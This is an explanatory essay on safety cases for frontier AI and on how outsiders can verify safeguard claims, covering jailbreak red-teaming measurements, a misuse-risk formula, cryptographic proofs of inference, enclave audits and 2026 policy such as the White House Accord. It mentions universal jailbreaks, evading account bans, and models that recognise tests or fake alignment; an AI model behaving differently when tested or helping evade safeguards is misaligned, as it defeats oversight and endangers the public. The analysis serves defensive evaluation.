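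Under this kind of regulation, the authorities set a goal and the operator has to argue that its system meets it. This suits complicated or unusual machines, for which no standard list of tests would be enough. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the method for advanced AI, both within companies and in government regulation. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the method could help companies keep the promises they made in Seoul.

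The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability case. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs a case based on safeguards, which requires showing how well they withstand attack.

### Measuring how far safeguards slow an attacker

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such a case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a stated amount, T, to the expected harm. T could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year.

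The developer has to support several narrower claims:

- The assistant can exceed T only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- The tests do not underestimate the risk, now or over the next month.
- The current estimate is below T.
- If the risk starts to rise towards T, the developer will correct it within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

To test the safeguards, experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the whole pathway. Red-teamers then try to get answers in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Most field tests report only whether red-teamers found a universal jailbreak or how long the first one took. The curve also shows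 how much work remains after the first success.

Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. So the main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells team members when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods the team cannot try, such as using someone else's identity.

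The testers must be at least as capable as the novices they stand in for and must want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. The testers may also buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could.

Suppose a request takes 1.2 hours to jailbreak on average. The system bans an account after every 20 requests, and opening a new one takes eight hours, which adds 0.4 hours per request. If a novice needs five answers for each eight-hour day of progress, the safeguards add 5 × (1.2 + 0.4) = 8 hours to each of those days, doubling the length of the project.

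### From delay to expected harm

The next step is to estimate how much a delay reduces the risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist, so the integral is the average chance of success. The harm attributable to the assistant, which the paper calls uplift, is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for R with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently by mistake.)

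The red team's results enter through the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The labels "pre" and "post" refer to the assistant before and after the developer adds safeguards. The equation means that attackers make the same progress as they would with an unprotected assistant but take longer. Some give up before they succeed.

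As an invented example, suppose there are 90 attempts a year, of which 60 last one month, 20 last five months and ten last a full year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without an assistant, an attempt lasting t months has a 0.001% × t² chance of success. An unprotected assistant makes the chance ten times as high, so a year-long attempt has about a 1.4% chance.

The expected damage is then $20 million a year with no assistant and $200 million with an unprotected one. If safeguards double the time needed, an attacker who persists for a year makes only six months' progress. Because the chance of success grows with the square of the time, halving the progress divides the expected damage by four, to $50 million. The protected assistant therefore adds $30 million a year compared with no assistant, which is acceptable if T is $50 million.

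| Change to the example | Damage the assistant adds per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $30 million |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage per success | $60 million |
| Each request takes half as long to jailbreak, bans included | $69 million |
| The unprotected assistant doubles the novice's chance of success again | $80 million |
| A universal jailbreak becomes public and nobody fixes it | $180 million |

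An error by a factor of two in any of these estimates would take the result above T. Experts would have trouble estimating most of them that accurately, since nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how often they succeed. But only the evasion time can suddenly fall to almost nothing, and such a fall would have by far the largest effect. The most important assumption in the example is therefore that each attacker must do the jailbreaking alone.

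Even if nobody publishes a universal jailbreak, an attacker who finds one can reuse it, so their effort no longer grows with the number of requests. The six hours that the UK institute's testers spent on GPT-5.5 would be less than one working day of a year-long project. A novice would presumably need longer, unless someone else supplied the method.

The ten most persistent attackers account for 72% of the risk in this example. Safeguards that deter only attackers who would have given up within a few months anyway would barely reduce the total risk, even if they deterred many people.

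A cautious developer should also use a low estimate of Q, the number of requests a novice needs. Clymer and colleagues recommend a high estimate in order to be cautious, but in their equation a high estimate makes the safeguards look better, because every extra request takes the attacker more time. If novices needed only half as many requests as the developer assumed, the safeguards would slow them half as much, and the added damage in the example would again be $69 million.

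Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally more useful than no model. That seems right if the developer publishes the whole range of plausible results. Publishing only the $30 million figure would give a false impression of precision.

### When a jailbreak becomes public

The imaginary developer has to keep testing after release, since many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. Its red team keeps looking for jailbreaks for months and watches the internet for new methods. The developer adds known jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. If the estimate approaches T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

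Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which all the safeguards suddenly fail. Novices who are halfway through an attempt speed up but still need time to finish. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

The simulation covers only one failure. In the $50 million example, one month a year with a public universal jailbreak would raise the annual figure from $30 million to about $42.5 million, and two would raise it to $55 million. These averages are somewhat too high because they assume that the risk jumps immediately. Still, developers should include the expected number of failures in the calculation, especially since testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

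The method also works only if an attack takes weeks and many requests. If a jailbroken model could help someone do great damage in a few days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases, which may include many cyberattacks, as an open problem.

The evidence that the developer will act in time is its own written policies. A developer can change such policies, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, so a safety case that relies on a promise to restrict access should lapse if the developer withdraws the promise.

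### Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety arguments

Anthropic had to make an argument of this kind in practice in 2025. In February it reported "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" (quoted by Clymer and colleagues), and in May it activated those protections for Claude Opus 4. Its report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, described this as a precaution, because Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons but could no longer rule it out.

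The report based its case on several layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, monitoring and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. This is much like the imaginary developer's argument. But Anthropic's policy set no numerical limit on risk, so the report had no equivalent of T to meet. Readers could judge whether the protections sounded sensible, but they had no calculation to redo with a more pessimistic estimate.

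OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines for training, where the main worry is that the model itself will misbehave. It argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, before continuing the run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complications.

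*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's (卜) article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines' procedure for challenging the argument. Another member of the team looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the argument is valid. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

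These rules are more specific about who must approve the argument than about how strong it has to be. According to Bu, a veto can stop a run, but the rules set no level of risk at which anyone must use it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that covers research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A safety case for research does not automatically hold for release, because the public will attack a model in ways that staff would not. Reviewers therefore have to check which earlier claims still hold at each new stage.

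### Confirmation bias and hidden doubt

People who argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who wrote the aircraft type's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, published in 2009, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

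Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, fears something similar in AI companies and argues that they should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were supposed to do this too.

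Someone has to be responsible for attacking the argument. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible way to do that, though its author is a colleague of the people whose work it might stop. Paying red-teamers to raise the estimated risk gives them a better incentive, but they test only the safeguards and would not question whether the developer had analyzed the right pathway to harm.

A reader who finds every claim in a safety case convincing could still easily put too much trust in the conclusion, because small doubts about each claim add up. Clymer and colleagues' example rests on ten bottom-level claims, not counting the final comparison with T. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. The real figure could be higher, since some of the claims are probably correlated, and one false claim would not necessarily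 make the assistant dangerous.

Six of the ten claims depend at least partly on expert assessment. Experts judge, for example, whether the harmful requests are representative and whether the risk model's assumptions are cautious. If the same people make several of these judgments, one mistaken belief could affect all of them. Developers can reduce this problem by asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers and showing how the conclusion changes across those ranges.

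Some of the remaining evidence is already out of date. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A developer could still defend the assumption for a model that is only supposed to refuse novices, but would now need new evidence.

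### The safety engineers' critique

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for AI, but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not most of the practice. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start designing the system. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and keep records until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for finished models at release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because they pass tests at the end.

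They also find technical faults. One published template links evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Hilton and colleagues suggest a separate safety case for the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues think this would hide how decisions at different stages affect each other. The success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is not a reason to expect success with AI if AI developers leave out the methods that made it possible.

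The criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available, and they describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". But they start with a model that already has a dangerous ability. An engineer trained in the older method would first ask whether the developer could have kept the model from gaining that ability, for example by leaving certain material out of its training data. Clymer and colleagues mention this option in an appendix, where they warn that much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses. OpenAI's guidelines are closer to the older practice because they require an argument before and during training.

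British safety law also sets a stricter test than a fixed threshold. Operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer in the numerical example could stop at $30 million because T is $50 million. Under the British rule, it would also have to adopt any cheap safeguard that reduced the figure further.

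Feakins and colleagues give their own example of a safety case, whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and help with weapons. For each risk, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. The example shows where early decisions fit in more clearly than most AI safety cases do, but it doesn't estimate how much risk would remain after these controls.

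Established safety engineering is also less useful against attackers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers usually assure a system for its intended use under specified conditions, not against people trying to misuse it. They must also draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, which Long thinks is difficult for very capable AI. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate. Better safety engineering could reduce what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, but developers would still need adaptive attacks to find out how hard the model is to jailbreak.

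### Safety cases as a condition for release

Some people in the AI industry want to make a convincing safety case a condition for releasing a model, with outside auditors to judge it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects this to end in "safetywashing", where companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

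Westover also argues that a model can be dangerous before it is released, because AI companies are not secure enough to stop a determined government from stealing their work. Theft is a problem even for the narrow misuse case. Part of Clymer and colleagues' argument that safeguards will stay in place is that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them, but a thief with a copy of the model could run it without any filters.

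As an immediate measure, Westover would prefer simple limits on development, such as a six-month wait before companies may use a new model for AI research. Such a rule would be much easier to enforce than a judgment about a complicated argument. But companies would still need some way to assess whether their safeguards against misuse were good enough for the public.

The danger of safetywashing depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If a release requires a convincing argument that the model is safe, a confused or incomplete safety case is a reason to refuse. Westover worries that in practice, auditors will approve a model unless they find strong evidence of danger. A confusing safety case would then help the developer, because auditors would find it harder to show what was wrong with it.

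## Whether outsiders can check the claims

Auditors who judge a safety case need to know that its evidence applies to the product people use. A company could test one model and serve another, choose only tests it expected to pass, or change the model after testing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-teaming can expose safety problems but can't show that the served model is the expected version.

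Cryptography and secure hardware can now show which model a company tested and whether it still runs that model. The quality of the test depends on the auditors' skill, independence and access.

### Proving a test result without revealing the model

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can still publish a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combine this hash with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Their method has four steps:

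1. The company translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the usual way.
3. For each answer, it makes a proof that a model with the published hash gives that answer to that question. It can publish all the proofs or combine them into a single proof of the score.
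4. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that the same model produced it.

The company can answer users immediately and make any proofs afterwards. It also doesn't need to prove every answer. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of answers, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Catching a substitution in 0.1% of answers with the same confidence would take about 3,000 challenges.

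In 2024 the method worked only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte key to produce a proof for one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. Other teams have since produced proofs for much larger models. In the table, the figures for zkLLM, an earlier system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for the two newest systems come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

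| System | Parameters | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The proofs are still expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. Solberg, who built the rival system Sable at MoonMath.ai, reports an overhead of 41 to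 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely.

A company could feasibly do this for a fixed set of tests. FlashProve takes nine seconds per proof, so proving the 58,000 clean attempts that testers need for a strong claim about an attacker with 1,000 tries would take at least six days on one graphics processor. But by default, each proof covers only one token of output. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly.

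### The model in the proof and the model in use

These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally run language models with rounded decimals, which give slightly different results on different machines. The teams therefore build a whole-number version of each model and prove what that version does. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

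Such differences may hardly matter for ordinary questions. In Solberg's tests, whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics. But a jailbreak can depend on whether the first few words of an answer are a refusal, so red-team results for the original may not hold for the whole-number version. A company that wants to rely on these proofs should test the whole-number version and serve it to customers.

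*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving what the ordinary server computed, within a tolerance for rounding. To save work, the system checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The check would catch a company that serves a cheaper model throughout, but it could miss dangerous instructions inserted into an answer. Lowering the limit to 10% of tokens would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

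A company could also run many tests in private and prove only its best result. Outsiders can prevent this by choosing the questions after the company has published the model's hash. Tests about weapons are harder to check, because nobody should publish the questions or the answers. The company can hide both and still prove its score. But South and colleagues accept that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and readers who can't see the test can't tell whether the questions were difficult or the automated judge was accurate.

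### Audits inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. The chip also signs a record of the software loaded into the enclave, and outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. This is the usual form of attestation, which is technical proof of which model or program was run.

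*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit procedure for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other. The company can first have an enclave compress the model and certify which original it came from. For the audit, the company sends its encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test software and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result. The chip signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model, the software and the questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. When customers later use the model, another enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log, starts only if the two match, and signs each answer.

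The company never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights. Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They report that it cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but their prices give that ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor.

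Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model on a graphics processor with built-in protection, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between several such processors, which let an enclave hold a model too large for one chip. Microsoft sells a service that publishes which versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

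Outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's security. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such hardware. An auditor can repeat the test on another manufacturer's chips, which makes a result harder to fake, but then a flaw in either kind of chip could leak the weights.

The audited model may also differ from the one customers use. If a company audits a compressed copy and serves the original, outsiders can use the log to verify that the copy came from the original, but not that the two resist attacks equally well. In the prototype, the compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original.

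### Filters and updates

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the safeguards around the model. If Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5's outer filters, the hash would stay the same. A useful attestation would have to cover the filters, the system prompt and the software that connects them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the chip's signed record includes the expected hashes of the model's files, and the software refuses to load files that don't match. The same check could cover a filter. Account monitoring is much harder to attest because it depends partly on decisions by staff.

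Any update to the attested files changes their hash, so outsiders can see that an old result no longer applies. An enclave can rerun automated tests after each update, but nobody can repeat thousands of hours of human red-teaming for every patch. Some updates don't require it. If a company adds a filter that can only block more answers, and changes nothing else, attacks that failed before will still fail. Attestation could confirm that the filter was the only change. If the company retrains the model instead, attacks that failed before might succeed.

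### How much auditors need to see

Most outside auditors of leading models have only been able to send questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. Auditors can't guarantee how a system behaves from a limited number of queries without further assumptions, and if they see only the final answers, they can't test a filter separately from the model. A company that knows the questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

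Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. Access to the model's internals would let auditors use gradients to find stronger attacks, search its internal activity for dangerous knowledge, and retrain it slightly to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back. Access to documents, training data and the company's own test results would let them look for problems where the developer took shortcuts.

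*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum for an informative audit because they show how the particular system behaves. The two papers are compatible, since queries can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

Casper and colleagues base their case for deeper access partly on image models, where attacks that use gradients are far stronger than attacks that don't. Later experiments weaken this part of the case, because people using ordinary queries have often done better against language models than automated searches. The argument about separate components has held up better, and OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute some access of this kind.

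Companies worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and that financial auditors handle secrets under contracts and professional rules. Zero-knowledge proofs don't replace this access, because they show outsiders that the company reported a test honestly but reveal nothing that would help an auditor design a better test.

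### The White House Accord

In the United States, outside auditing of frontier models is still voluntary at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

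- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which asked for outside red-teaming but not for an auditor of the company's controls. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

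The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

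On these dates, companies may hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. The standards will be internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether the rules are strict enough. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so customers may learn only that an audit took place unless the company publishes the findings.

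### Who is qualified to audit

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or leave the largest risks out of the assessment. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also asks for rules, arguing that careful auditors need protection from competitors who do the work badly.

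Both writers have a financial interest in the answer. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and the other writer is a working auditor. Strict entry requirements would help established firms keep out competitors. But Desai's description of the gap is accurate, and anyone can check it against the text of the accord.

Desai argues that technical evaluators understand attacks and professional auditors understand controls and evidence, but that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Field tests support this. An accredited auditor who worked through a fixed list of attacks, such as FAR.AI's, might have approved GPT-5.5, which the UK institute's specialists jailbroke. Skilled red-teamers can also have conflicts of interest, since developers often pay them and decide whether to invite them back.

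Desai also mentions a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC, which combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are better than a single certificate, but a product that changes every few weeks could go through several versions between tests.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model without the company's agreement, either to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine the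 provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In principle, this could give evaluators much of the access that Casper and colleagues want. The public would still have to trust the Commission's experts, who may be unable to publish details of a working jailbreak. The Commission also needs a standard to judge against, but the Code of Practice doesn't specify how much attack a safeguard must withstand.

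### Towards common measures

GovAI's 2026 report on biological misuse proposes a way to make companies' claims comparable. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate of false positives. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have. Companies that sell the same model through several channels would report on each channel, because the safeguards may differ. They would also explain how they strengthen the safeguards as the model's biological abilities grow, and how they reassess them after new findings. Vetted scientists could have fewer restrictions in exchange for extra oversight.

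The report acknowledges that existing evaluations focus on the model and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine evidence on all three and indicate which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. These levels would be more informative than FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which covers only prepared attacks, but evaluators would first need a reliable way to test account monitoring.

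The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides common names for attacks and defences. These would help auditors compare reports, since researchers often use different names for the same attack, but the taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark.

European standards are meant to be more directly useful to regulators. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attacks, including adversarial examples. Once the EU formally adopts a harmonised standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they were aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The standards are mainly for high-risk systems, so they won't settle how hard a general chatbot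 should be to jailbreak.

### What an outsider could check in December 2026

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A known jailbreak no longer works on a public chatbot | Anyone with an account and the jailbreak | That the company treats the tester like other users |
| A theorem about the software around a model is correct | Anyone with the proof files and a checker | That the definitions fit the product |
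| An open-weight model produced a particular answer | Anyone with a proof, for a whole-number version | The cryptography and the checking program |
| A closed model got a stated score and is still in use | Anyone, if the company uses attestation or proofs | The chip maker or the cryptography, and the quality of the test |
| Account monitoring stops persistent attackers | An auditor or regulator with inside access | The auditor, and a test method that is still undeveloped |
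| No universal jailbreak exists | Nobody | – |

Outsiders can check many of the claims in this table only if the company cooperates. They can try jailbreaks on Claude or ChatGPT without asking permission, although the company may ban their accounts. But they cannot attest a closed model without the company's help. The hardware for attestation now adds little to the cost, so a company that claims a particular test result could let customers confirm that they are using the tested version, at least for services that run on suitable chips.
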